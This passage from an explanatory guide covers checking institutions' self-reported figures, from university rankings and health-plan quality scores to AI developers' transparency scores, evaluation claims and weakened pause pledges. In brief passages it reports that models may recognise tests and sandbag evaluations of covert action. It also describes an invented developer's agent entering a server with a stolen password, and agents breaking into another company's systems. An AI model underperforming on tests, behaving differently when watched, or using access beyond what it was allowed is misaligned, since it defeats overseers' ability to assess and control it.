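| Undergraduate classes with under 20 students | 82.5% | 62.7% to 66.9% | 57% |
| Undergraduate classes with 50 or more | 8.9% | 10.6% to 12.4% | |
| Full-time faculty with the highest degree in their field | 100% | At most 96% | 95.3% |
| Non-medical faculty working full-time | 96.5% | 74.1% | |
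| Students per faculty member | 6 | 8 to 11 | |

For class sizes, Thaddeus compiled a spreadsheet from Columbia's online course directory, which gives the enrolment of every class. The ranking counts only classes with at least one undergraduate, and the directory doesn't show which these are, so he calculated the answer twice, once as if undergraduates took none of the 939 advanced classes in doubt and once as if they took all of them. The true figure had to lie somewhere near the range between the two results, and neither came close to 82.5%. A checker with incomplete data about an AI developer can often do the same, by working out the most generous answer the evidence allows and seeing whether the developer's figure is even better.

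Columbia's percentage of full-time faculty was easier to check, because the university had given the federal government different numbers. It reported 173 part-time non-medical faculty to U.S. News and 1,662 to the government, for what appeared to be roughly the same group of people. A report can therefore be checked against another that the same organization wrote for a reader with different powers. Checkers have similar opportunities with AI developers, who now make statements to investors, regulators and customers as well as in system cards.

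Thaddeus noticed other warning signs. Columbia had reported exactly six students per faculty member every year since 2008. It also declined to publish the Common Data Set, a standard form that every other Ivy League university posted online. Universities that published the form had to disclose that some of their faculty lacked doctorates, which hurt their ranking.

I Love the Upper West Side, a neighbourhood news site, reported that U.S. News asked Columbia in March 2022 to substantiate its data and later dropped the university from the ranking. That September, Columbia acknowledged in *Provost Mary Boyce Announces Release of Two Common Data Sets* (2022) that it had reported class sizes incorrectly and had overcounted faculty with the highest degree in their field. It attributed the errors to "outdated and/or incorrect methodologies". The corrected class-size figure of 57% is for autumn 2021,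 later than the period used for the ranking, so it can't be compared directly with Thaddeus's estimate.

U.S. News then recalculated Columbia's rank, using federal data and values it assigned where it had no outside source, and put the university 18th. According to The Daily Beast's *Columbia University Tumbles Down U.S. News and World Report's Rankings*, Thaddeus thought that a fall of 16 places in a year discredited the whole ranking. Students sued, claiming that Columbia had submitted false data to improve its rank. Reuters' *Columbia to pay $9 million to settle lawsuit* (2025) reported a preliminary settlement, subject to a judge's approval. Columbia said it deeply regretted the deficiencies in its reporting. TaxProf Blog's *Columbia Settles Class Action Lawsuit Over Its Submission of Incorrect Data* (2025) explained that the settlement covered about 22,000 former students, who would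 get about $273 each if all of them applied.

### Gaming with true figures

Columbia also benefited from figures that may have been accurate. Thaddeus argued that its graduation rates and similar results looked good partly because they excluded its many transfer students, and that its performance on some of these measures would fall sharply if U.S. News counted those students. Checking the published rate against student records would not reveal the effect of excluding them.

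*Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, describes how such distortions arise and draws largely on interviews with staff at American law schools. Reactivity is change in behaviour caused by being measured. Law schools changed what they did because U.S. News ranked them, and some of the changes had little to do with teaching law. The ranking counted the entrance-test scores of full-time students, so some schools moved applicants with weaker scores into part-time programmes. It counted faculty in the autumn, so some schools discouraged professors from taking leave then but allowed it in spring. Some gave their own unemployed graduates temporary jobs, which raised the employment rate.

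A school that did all of this could answer the whole questionnaire truthfully, but its figures would be less useful to applicants than before, because the school would have changed what was measured without improving what applicants cared about. Espeland and Sauder also described a self-fulfilling effect, in which applicants and donors respond to small differences in rank and so help make them real.

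Larkfield's outside test is an example of this. If an index gives a point for having an outside firm test each model, Larkfield can earn it by hiring a firm for three days, and the checker will correctly mark the claim as supported. To notice the problem, the checker has to look at things the index doesn't count, such as how long the firm had and whether it could switch off the model's safeguards. Measurers can also change their questions from year to year, which makes gaming harder but also makes trends harder to follow.

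### The White House pledges

Wang and colleagues used a similar procedure to score companies on their promises to the White House. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each in the commitments' own wording, and gave each of the 16 companies a 1 or a 0 on every indicator. Two of the researchers scored all 480 combinations separately, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363, about three quarters, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement came from vague promises, since it is hard to decide, for instance, what a company must do to have "protected children".

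| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made images and audio | 92% | Many companies got full marks because they make neither |
| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 reported capabilities; five reported safety evaluations |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection documented trust and safety teams with enough power |
| Sharing information | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic documented sharing with government |
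| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws) | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk listed |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company documented helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Securing model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

OpenAI had the highest total score, 83%, and Apple, the last to sign, had the lowest, 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and the other ten companies 41%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the early signatories, including all six Forum members, had practices that fitted the commitments better. Since the scores depend on what a company publishes, a bigger policy and communications staff would also raise them.

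A zero in this study means that the search found no public documents good enough to show that the company had kept that part of the promise. In the procedure's terms, every zero counts as "unsupported", which does not prove that the company broke its pledge. A company that secures its model weights but never says so publicly gets the same zero as one that leaves them unprotected. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues used only information that the companies had disclosed by the end of 2024, so the scores don't reflect leaks, press reports or anything published later.

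A score of 1 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it rests on the company's own account. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child sexual exploitation. The scorers did reject some claims of compliance. Meta argued that publishing material about its models fulfilled the promise to share information, but they required sharing beyond public disclosure. They also rejected Salesforce's claim, which cited rewards for people who find security flaws without specifying that these covered its AI systems.

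The need for secrecy does not fully explain the low average score on model weights. Each of the three indicators was met by at least one company, so companies could evidently disclose something about each. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each documented two of the three. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 23% in another. The higher figure comes from a chart that gives Palantir full marks, but the text lists Palantir among the eleven companies that scored zero. The overall average rounds to 53% either way.

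### Whether test results support the conclusions

A developer can publish a genuine test result and draw a conclusion that doesn't follow from it. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* examined the evaluations that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published for the o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 generation of models. The companies concluded that most of these models lacked dangerous capabilities but usually didn't explain how the results supported that conclusion.

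On biological weapons, OpenAI reported four tests of o3. The model did well on one that OpenAI described as near saturation, meaning it was becoming too easy to be informative, and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help, without saying what result would have led it to a different conclusion. Google DeepMind published results from six multiple-choice tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro but no human scores to compare them with. Anthropic stated that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold of concern but mostly didn't explain what the thresholds on its individual tests meant.

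The reports on hacking had similar gaps. OpenAI's Deep Research model solved 70% of a set of professional-level challenges, but OpenAI did not say what score would count as dangerous. DeepMind didn't either, though its scores were low enough to make its conclusion plausible. For one group of tests on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic wrote only that the model did generally better than an earlier one, which had already passed two of the three tests.

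AI Lab Watch judged the companies' claims unsupported, but it did not show that o3 or Sonnet 4 was dangerous, and the companies may have had good reasons that they left out. Developers could easily adopt its remedy, which is to state next to each result how they interpret it and what would change their minds. Comparing a system card with its predecessor can also help. Anthropic had written of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that one biology test was saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. In its Claude 4 report, it listed the models' results on that test as below the threshold without mentioning its earlier statement.

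Some conclusions also rested on scores that were too low. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, for example by giving it suitable tools and enough attempts. On part of a test of AI research skills, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for an older model, Sonnet 3.6, while METR had got 0.51 with the same model. Anthropic cautioned that the two scores weren't directly comparable but didn't explain why. On the companion site AI Safety Claims, introduced in *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, the same critic objected to Anthropic's claim that Claude 3.7 Sonnet couldn't do software tasks lasting two to eight hours, because Anthropic seemed to have elicited too little from the model on at least one test.

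Allowing a model more attempts can greatly raise its score. A model that solves a task one time in ten has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent tries (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A user who can recognise a correct answer benefits from the extra tries. DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research, then allowed several attempts and reported about 0.72. It reported both scores honestly, but readers need to know the number of attempts to understand either one.

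The clearest case of outsiders contradicting a developer's results involves Meta. Other researchers repeated some of its hacking tests with better elicitation, and the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. AI Lab Watch still thinks Meta's model did not have dangerous hacking abilities. Meta's conclusion was correct, but its test results could not support it, and the same method might have failed badly on a more capable model.

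All of these models are now old, and developers' claims have changed. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI later began to say that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. They then had to show that their safeguards would stop extremists from misusing the models or stealing the weights. Outsiders can partly test the safeguards against misuse by trying to get forbidden answers from the released product. They can't safely or legally test the protection against theft, and Wang and colleagues also found the least public evidence about model weights.

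Developers have also begun to publish alignment assessments, which are meant to show whether a model would act against its developer's intentions. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, argues that system cards and risk reports overstate how reliable these assessments are. Models can probably recognise many tests as tests, and might deliberately do badly on tests of whether they can act covertly. In its first *Frontier Risk Report*, METR broadly agreed with the companies that the assessments are reliable, but with more uncertainty. The disagreement is about how to interpret the tests, and more tests of the same kind may not resolve it. If a model behaves differently when it knows it is being tested, an outside tester who repeats the developer's evaluation could get the same reassuring result.

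## Reading refusals, delays and rewritten commitments

When a developer stops reporting, outsiders have nothing to check, but its silence can still be informative because companies with bad results have more reason to stop. American health plans provided a good test of this idea in the late 1990s. Many published quality scores one year and stopped the next, so researchers could see how each plan had been doing shortly before it stopped.

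### Health plans that stopped publishing

Health maintenance organisations (HMOs) are American health plans that usually cover care only from their own network of doctors and hospitals. The National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), which accredits them, collects standard scores that measure the share of eligible patients who got recommended care, such as a mammogram or a full course of vaccinations. Publishing the scores was voluntary except for plans with Medicare patients, and a plan that refused could still be accredited.

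McCormick, Himmelstein and colleagues (2002), writing in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, checked whether the plans that published in 1997 published again in 1998, then did the same for the plans that published in 1998. They ranked the plans by their average position on nine measures and compared the bottom third with the top third. They also called the plans that seemed to have dropped out, to avoid counting a merger or a name change as a withdrawal.

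| | Plans that published in 1997 | Plans that published in 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of plans | 329 | 292 |
| Stopped publishing the next year | 161 (49%) | 67 (23%) |
| Odds of stopping, bottom third relative to top third | 3.6 times as high | 5.7 times as high |
| 95% confidence interval | 2.1 to 7.0 | 2.7 to 17.7 |

The odds ratios adjust for plan type and how each plan collected its data. They are easy to misread, because odds differ a lot from probabilities when an event is common. Suppose a third of the top plans stopped publishing, which is odds of one to two. Odds 3.6 times as high would mean that 64% of the bottom plans stopped, about twice the share of top plans. HealthDay's *Worst HMOs Don't Let Public Know Their Flaws* (2002) described the bottom plans as three to four times more likely to stop in 1998, which overstates the result. On single measures, the bottom third was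 1.6 to 2.7 times as likely to stop that year.

The cost of collecting data can't explain most of the withdrawals. Just over half of the plans that stopped publishing still collected their scores and sent them to the NCQA, but refused to make them public. Investor-owned plans were more likely to withdraw than nonprofit plans in the first year, but in both groups, plans with poor scores were more likely to withdraw. McCormick and colleagues thought the most likely reason was that managers feared, or already knew, that their plan would score badly again. They had no direct evidence of the managers' thinking, and some managers may have believed the comparison was unfair because auditors had not checked every plan's data.

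The study also had to use the previous year's score in place of the one a plan withheld. This probably made the link look weaker than it was, because a low-scoring plan that had improved would tend to keep publishing.

The NCQA rejected the conclusion and called its system "effective", according to The Harvard Crimson. It had earlier taken the higher scores of plans that published as a sign that the system worked, but those plans would also score higher if weak plans stopped publishing. Critics quoted by HealthDay objected that the findings rested on old data, which is a fair reason not to judge the plans of 2002 by them. The age of the data matters less for understanding how organisations behave when they can withdraw a bad score with few consequences.

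Health plans in this market seem to have lost little by withholding their scores. Employers chose plans mainly on price and patients seldom consulted the scores, so too few of them penalised silence for unravelling to start.

Withdrawals also distort the average. If five plans score 80 and five score 40, the average is 60. If three of the weak plans then stop publishing, the average of the published scores rises to about 69, although care has not improved. In 1998 only about a third of HMOs published their scores, so the true national average was unknown.

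### Why the transparency scores fell

AI developers have withdrawn from measurement too, though the numbers are much smaller. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) publishes with researchers at other universities, scores developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Stanford CRFM (2024) asked 19 companies to write a report answering the questions, and 14 (74%) agreed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reported that 7 of 23 (30%) agreed a year later, and that the average score had fallen from 58 to 41.

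The drop in participation partly reflects whom the researchers asked, because the two lists of companies were different. All seven companies that wrote reports in 2025 had also done so in 2024, so half of the original 14 came back and nobody else on the longer list agreed. Some of the 14 may not have received an invitation, since the index excludes developers that released no new model in 2025.

The average score also depends on which companies are included, but the effect runs in the opposite direction to the one in the health plan data. The NCQA left the plans that refused out of its published average, whereas the index included six companies that had sent no report and scored them from public documents. Four of the six were new to the index. The published scores allow a rough estimate of how much of the fall in the average came from the change in which companies were scored.

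| Companies and year of their scores | Average | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 companies in the 2024 index | 58 | |
| The nine of them that the index scored again, at their 2024 scores | 55.3 | −2.7 |
| The same nine, at their 2025 scores | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| The nine plus the four newcomers, at their 2025 scores | 40.7 | −8.5 |

The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5, and adding them accounts for about half of the 17-point fall. They may well have been just as secretive in 2024, when the index didn't cover them. Only the drop of about six points among the nine returning companies could reflect a change in behaviour, and their individual results differed widely.

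| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Who drafted the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | IBM |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | Writer |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | AI21 Labs |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | The index's researchers |
| Google | 47 | 41 | Google |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | Amazon |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | OpenAI |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | Meta |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | The index's researchers |

(Wan and colleagues give two scores each for Anthropic and Meta in 2025. The tables use the higher ones, which fit the published average.)

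Harder questions explain some of the drop. Only 9 of the 100 questions stayed the same, 55 were new, and the other 36 came from rewriting, splitting or merging older ones. In 2024 a company could earn a point by clearly describing several things its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. But a few questions became easier. A company now needs to disclose only its five largest sources of data instead of all of them, and it gets credit for naming a supplier as the holder of the missing information. IBM's score of 95 also shows that a willing company could answer nearly everything, although IBM's models are small and cheap compared with Google's or OpenAI's.

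A company's score also depends on who drafts its report. Companies that wrote their own scored about twice as high on average as those that left the drafting to the researchers, partly because they could disclose unpublished information. To test whether they were also more open in general, Wan and colleagues compared the two groups on six questions that any outsider could answer, such as whether a developer publishes a change log. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points out of six, and the others averaged 3.5. Companies that refused were somewhat less open even on questions where refusing did not affect the available evidence.

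Mistral's score fell 37 points for several of these reasons. The company faced harder questions and didn't write its own report. The index also scored a different kind of model, because anyone could download the weights of Mistral's 2024 flagship but not those of its 2025 flagship.

The best evidence that companies are disclosing less comes from comparing a company's answers on the same subject in both years.

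| Company | Subject | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Amount of training data | 1.2 trillion tokens (fragments of text) | No answer |
| OpenAI | Supplier of computing power | Microsoft Azure | No answer |
| Meta | Chips used in training | 16,000 Nvidia A100s | The type of chip but not the number |
| Meta | Behaviour its model should avoid | A list of risk categories | No such list |
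| OpenAI | How it enforces its usage policy | A full paragraph on reviewers, automated checks, warnings and bans | A remark that the model can refuse some image requests |

These are real losses of information, but only the last two rows have much to do with safety. The fall from 58 to 41 doesn't by itself show a decline in safety reporting, because the index also covers energy use, labour practices and the cost of training. Disclosure improved on at least one safety question, how companies protect their model weights from theft. Eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 index disclosed this, whereas Wang and colleagues had found nothing public from 11 of the 16 White House signatories at the end of 2024. The lists of companies differ, but Wan and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to companies that disclosed their measures because they were asked to for the index.

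In the health plan study, plans with poor scores dropped out. Comparing the nine returning companies' scores from 2024, before anyone dropped out, is a way to test for the same pattern among AI developers. The seven that wrote reports again had averaged 56, while Anthropic and Mistral, which didn't, had averaged 53. With only two dropouts and a gap of three points, the index provides no real evidence for or against the pattern.

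### Weighing a refusal

Seven companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, declined to take part in the 2025 index, and two others never replied. One company said it did not consider itself an AI developer, another said this kind of transparency was unsuitable for a company that sells to businesses, and a third said its staff were too busy. Wan and colleagues don't say which company gave which reason.

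A good way to test such a reason is to look for a company in the same position that did answer. The three highest scorers in the index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, so the second excuse is weak. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers give a developer more reason to be open, because they take on some of the model's risks when they build on it. Lack of time is more plausible. Companies had four weeks to answer 100 questions, with up to two more on request, and had to gather the answers from several teams. They then had a week to respond to their draft scores. This step alone raised the average score by almost ten points, so a low score can partly reflect how little staff time a company was willing to devote.

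Companies that take part can still refuse to answer individual questions, and some give better reasons than others. Anthropic gave the same statement, that the information was proprietary, for 27 of the 100 questions. Amazon acknowledged that it did not disclose the answers to 33, and Google acknowledged the same for 30. In some cases, Google also named a specific danger. For example, it said that revealing its training data sources could help someone plant harmful material in them.

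Specific reasons are more useful because outsiders can examine them. Google argued that disclosing how much computing power it used in training, combined with a model's design and a summary of its data, could help competitors work out its methods. IBM and Writer published their computing figures, which weakens Google's argument a little. But IBM put the whole cost of its model at about 10 million dollars, so competitors would probably learn more from Google's figure. Google also said it withheld its environmental impact because the industry has no standard way to measure it. That reason is less convincing, since a company can publish an estimate and describe its method. Meta published an estimate of its emissions from training.

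The same applies to security reasons. Google and Anthropic cite security for withholding some answers, yet both disclosed enough about how they protect their model weights to earn the point. They evidently found a level of detail they considered safe.

It also helps to check whether a company refuses every assessor. The table compares the Transparency Index with the Future of Life Institute's April 2026 safety survey for the companies that received the survey.

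| Company | Wrote a report for the 2024 index | Wrote a report for the 2025 index | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google (Google DeepMind in the survey) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | No, but commented on its draft scores | Yes |
| Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI | Not scored | No reply | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Not scored | No, but commented on its draft scores | No |
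| Mistral | Yes | No | No |
| xAI | Not scored | No | No |
| Alibaba | Not scored | No | No |

Z.ai ignored one request but answered the other, so its failure to reply is weak evidence of its general attitude. Anthropic left the drafting to the researchers in 2025 but discussed its scores with them at length. Mistral's record is more worrying, because it took part in 2024 and then turned down two different groups that wanted to measure it.

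The Future of Life Institute offers another possible reason why Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the survey. China's regulators steer developers through binding rules, draft rules and recommended standards, and companies there have less of a tradition of making voluntary safety commitments to the public. However, Z.ai operates under the same rules and did answer the survey.

Developers can also take part and disclose little. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, scored between 31 and 46 in 2025, in the middle of the index. Wan and colleagues suspect that large developers want to avoid an embarrassing rank but see little benefit in a high one. A company with that attitude will keep answering questionnaires but leave many answers blank.

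### Five answers out of nine

The survey is one part of the AI Safety Index, whose Summer 2026 edition covers 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and whistleblowing. The Future of Life Institute collected public evidence and the survey answers and gave them to seven outside experts. The experts graded each company in the areas they knew about and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0.

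Five of the nine companies answered the survey, and every one of them finished above every company that didn't.

| Answered the survey | Score | Did not answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Alibaba | 0.87 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | xAI | 0.65 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | DeepSeek | 0.47 |
| Meta | 1.32 | Mistral | 0.33 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | | |

This looks like the health plan result, but the evidence is weaker. The health plans had earned their scores before they withdrew. In the AI Safety Index, the experts saw the survey answers when they set the grades, and answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators, so a company that did not answer would have scored lower even if its safety work was just as good. The institute acknowledges that its reliance on public information makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor safety practice.

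The experts' comments help a little with this problem. xAI had answered earlier surveys, and it fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it didn't. The missing answers may explain some of that fall. But one expert also found "gaping holes" in xAI's published risk tests, which a completed survey wouldn't have filled.

Missing answers also make it hard to say how common a practice is. Suppose nine companies are asked about a safeguard, five answer, and four of those report having it. Reporting that 80% of companies have the safeguard means assuming that it is about as common among the four that didn't answer. The true share could be anywhere from 44% (four of nine), if none of those four has it, to 89% (eight of nine), if all of them do.

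If *n* companies receive the survey, *r* answer and *k* of those say yes, the true share lies between *k*/*n* and (*k* + *n* − *r*)/*n*. The gap between the two limits is (*n* − *r*)/*n*, the share of companies that didn't answer. For the companies that the Transparency Index asked to write reports, this gap was 26 percentage points in 2024 and 70 in 2025. An index can narrow the gap by researching the silent companies itself, as the Transparency Index did for six of them.

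An assumption can also narrow the range, if the reader states it. If silent companies are no more likely than the others to have the safeguard, the upper limit falls from 89% to 80%. The health plan study makes this assumption reasonable, though a company with good practices might be too busy to answer. The lower limit depends on the answers being true. If one of the four companies wrongly claimed to have the safeguard, only three of the nine are known to have it, and the lower limit drops to 33%.

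Whistleblowing policies are close to this example. Anthropic and OpenAI have published theirs. Meta and Google DeepMind have shared details in the survey or published related material, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline. The experts found no clear channel for whistleblowers at Z.ai, the fifth company that answered. The other four companies didn't answer, and they may have policies they haven't published. A reader can safely say that at least four of the nine companies have something in place, but "four of five" is accurate only for the companies that chose to answer.

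The same calculation helps prevent false trends. Suppose five of six companies report a safeguard one year, and one of those five skips the next survey without changing its practices. The share among companies that answer falls from 83% to 80%, and a careless reader may conclude that companies are abandoning the safeguard. Comparing only the companies that answered in both years avoids this mistake but makes a small group even smaller.

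### How long a developer takes to report

When a developer reports late, the parts of the delay are usually more informative than the total. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer whose quarterly log recorded an agent using a stolen password, had eventually made that incident public. The agent entered the server on 20 February, and staff noticed 11 days later, on 3 March. Larkfield notified the state on 17 March. A newspaper ran the story on 28 April, and Larkfield published its account on 30 April.

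| Interval | Days | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| From the event until staff noticed | 11 | How good the company's monitoring is |
| From noticing until the state knew | 14 | Whether the company met a legal deadline |
| From noticing until the company published | 58 | How willing it was to publish, or how long it needed to investigate |
| From the newspaper story until the company published | 2 | Whether exposure prompted the report |

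Larkfield would have met California's 15-day limit, if the law covered this kind of incident, and the public would still have waited 69 days from the event. A reader who saw only the total wouldn't know that Larkfield missed the intruding agent for a week and a half, and wouldn't see the last interval, which is the most suspicious. A company that publishes two days after a newspaper does may have planned to publish that week anyway, but it would need to show evidence of the plan, such as a draft it had already sent to a customer or regulator.

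Some delay is reasonable, because a developer may need to fix a weakness before describing it, and a hasty first account is often wrong. A short notice that an incident has occurred, with a date for the full report, gives the developer this time without hiding the incident. If the date passes with no report, readers can ask why the developer missed it.

Average disclosure delays can mislead because they cover only the incidents a developer has disclosed. If Larkfield publishes three incidents after ten days each and never mentions a fourth, its average is ten days, and it looks faster than a company that published all four but took two months over the worst. A developer also has more reason to hurry when somebody else could reveal the incident first, as Hugging Face could when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Comparisons between companies should therefore separate incidents with outside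 witnesses from those without, and count the known incidents that each company has still not described.

Test results can be late as well. The Transparency Index gives a company a point for testing a model before release and publishing the results at release. In 2025, 12 of the 13 companies earned the point for tests of what the model can do, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI earned it for tests of the model's risks. Wan and colleagues attribute the difference to the companies' interests, since good capability scores attract customers while risk results may invite lawsuits. A company without the point for risk tests may have published its results late, kept them to itself or never run the tests, and a reader would need to check which.

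A developer may omit a type of document for a new model that it published for an earlier one. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but had released none for Llama 4 at the time of the index's 2025 assessment. It did publish a model card for Llama 4, so a reader who checked only whether the model had documentation would have overlooked the missing report. Readers can find such omissions by comparing a new model's documents with those of the model it replaced.

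Deciding whether a system card is late also requires a release date, which can be unclear when a model is released in stages. Google describes a release that may begin with internal testing, move to trusted outside testers, then reach a small share of users and finally everyone. A developer could call any of the early stages a preview and promise the card for the last one. The date that matters for judging risk is when people outside the company's control could first use the model. A useful record includes that date, the date of the card, and the version of the model that the card describes.

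Use inside the company begins even earlier. OpenAI acknowledged in the survey evidence that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI was the only company to disclose anything about how its outside tests related to internal use. Its admission drew criticism, and the institute recommended that it assess these risks before staff use a model widely. The other eight companies may have done the same or worse. Readers who mark OpenAI down for its answer should treat the others as unknown, because a better mark would reward them for saying nothing.

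### Comparing two versions of a promise

Developers can also change their commitments. To compare two versions of a safety framework, it helps to break each commitment into the event that triggers it, the action that follows, any conditions, and the person who decides. Suppose Larkfield promised in its first framework to stop training any model that solved more than half of a set of hacking tasks until an outside reviewer had approved the model's safeguards. In the second version, Larkfield says it will consider a pause if a model may pose a serious hacking risk, taking into account whether its competitors have similar safeguards.

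| Part of the promise | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than half of the tasks solved | A "serious" risk |
| Action | Stop training | Consider a pause |
| Condition | None | Depends on competitors' safeguards |
| Who decides | An outside reviewer must approve the restart | Larkfield |

Every part has become weaker, though both versions could appear under the heading "Pausing dangerous development". A word count wouldn't reveal the change, since the second version may well be longer. The comparison should also list what the new version adds, such as a promise to monitor staff use of the model, because a framework can improve in one area while a central promise gets weaker.

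The reader also has good reason to be suspicious if Larkfield rewrote the trigger in the month when its newest model solved 48% of the tasks. But a developer can have honest reasons to replace a numerical limit. For example, a test may become so easy that it is no longer informative, and a limit tied to it would then trigger a needless pause. The developer can then explain what was wrong with the test and set a new limit on a better one, but that explanation wouldn't account for dropping the number altogether.

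In 2026 the Future of Life Institute concluded that four leading developers had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger limit.

| Developer | The change, as the institute and its experts describe it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It replaced a pledge to pause on its own with one to consider pausing, depending on competitors |
| OpenAI | Its updated framework leaves room to adjust requirements according to what competitors do |
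| Google DeepMind | It effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework |
| Meta | It has backed away from its commitments to pause |

Anthropic made its change in February 2026, in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The institute's experts still gave Anthropic's framework the highest grade of the nine companies, a B−. They praised its detailed definitions, its outside checks on whether the company follows its own procedures, and its outside reviews of risk reports. But one of them also thought the retreat on pausing had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Both judgements can be right, because a framework can describe risks more carefully than before and still commit the company to less when a risk appears. A reader should therefore track what a revision adds separately from what it removes.

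Developers defend conditional pledges by pointing to competition. If one company stops while its rivals continue, it may lose its lead without making the world any safer, and the most advanced models may then come from companies that take fewer precautions. A developer that believes this could honestly conclude that its old pledge was a mistake. It might also argue that announcing the change is better than leaving in place a promise it would break under pressure.

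The critics reply that such conditions spread. The institute's experts observed that developers now generally excuse themselves from strict rules when competitors don't follow similar ones, and the Future of Life Institute warned that this encourages a race to the bottom. If four companies each promise to pause once the other three have paused, all four can keep their promises without any of them ever pausing.

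Companies could escape this deadlock by agreeing to stop together. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive expressed support for a pause. But their proposals required several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on the same terms that others could verify. The Future of Life Institute objected that the proposals don't define what would start a pause, what would end it, or who would judge.

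The argument about competition is serious and may justify a conditional promise, but not a vague one. A developer could commit to pausing within 30 days of three named competitors publishing the same commitment, with a stated test result as the trigger. Outsiders could then see whether the condition had been met and whether the company had kept its promise. If the company promises only to "consider" a pause, outsiders have nothing to check, because it can consider one briefly and then continue.

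Who decides on a release matters as much as how a commitment is worded, because even a precise limit offers little protection if the executives who want to release a model can set that limit aside. OpenAI's leadership can override its internal Safety Advisory Group, and the institute's experts found it unclear who at Google DeepMind has the authority to halt a release.

A regulator, large customer or anyone else whose plans depend on a pledge can ask the developer to apply the old and new versions to its last few models. If the old version would have required a pause and the new one would not have, the developer should be able to name the model and explain why it was safe to continue. If neither version would have changed any decision, the old pledge may have been weaker in practice than it looked.

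## Spotting pressure on the people who do the measuring

A developer that dislikes a measurement can also put pressure on the people who make it. Evaluators, index makers and the developer's own safety researchers all need money, access or a job, and the developer often controls at least one of these. The published result may look normal despite the pressure, but there is usually evidence of it elsewhere.

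| Route | How the measured party uses it | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | It pays the measurer, or buys other services from it | Contracts, donor lists, accounts |
| Governance | It owns part of the measurer or has a say in who runs it | Results that change after senior managers see them |
| Access | It supplies the data or the models, and can stop | Gaps in what the measurer could examine, milder findings before a renewal |
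| Employment | It can promote, dismiss or hire the people involved | Departures soon after an awkward finding, exit agreements |
| Litigation | It sues, or demands documents | Court files, or the recipient's own account |
| Right to edit | It sees a draft and can remove passages | Redaction marks, differences between the draft and the final text |

Outsiders can find lawsuits and donor lists, but they rarely see drafts. In the best-documented case of pressure on someone doing the measuring, almost all of the evidence was in internal emails and old versions of a file.

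### The World Bank's *Doing Business* rankings

The World Bank lends to governments, and its member governments own it. From 2003 it also published *Doing Business*, a report on how easy their rules made life for local firms, and the 2006 edition added an overall ranking. By the 2018 edition the report covered 190 economies. Staff collected data from lawyers, accountants and other private contributors and scored each economy on ten topics, such as starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes. A measure like the number of days needed to register a firm became a score from 0 to 100:

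score = 100 × (worst − actual) / (worst − best)

If the slowest country took 100 days and the fastest took none, a country that took 20 days would score 80. The overall score was the simple average of the ten topic scores.

Some measures needed judgement. On the topic of getting credit, staff awarded up to 12 points for legal rights and 8 for credit information, so each point added 5 to a country's score on that topic and 0.5 to its overall score. The way staff interpreted a single law could therefore move a country past several others with similar scores. The economist Paul Romer, who was responsible for the 2017 edition, recalls in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* that he had expressed deep concern about how easily someone could manipulate the rankings.

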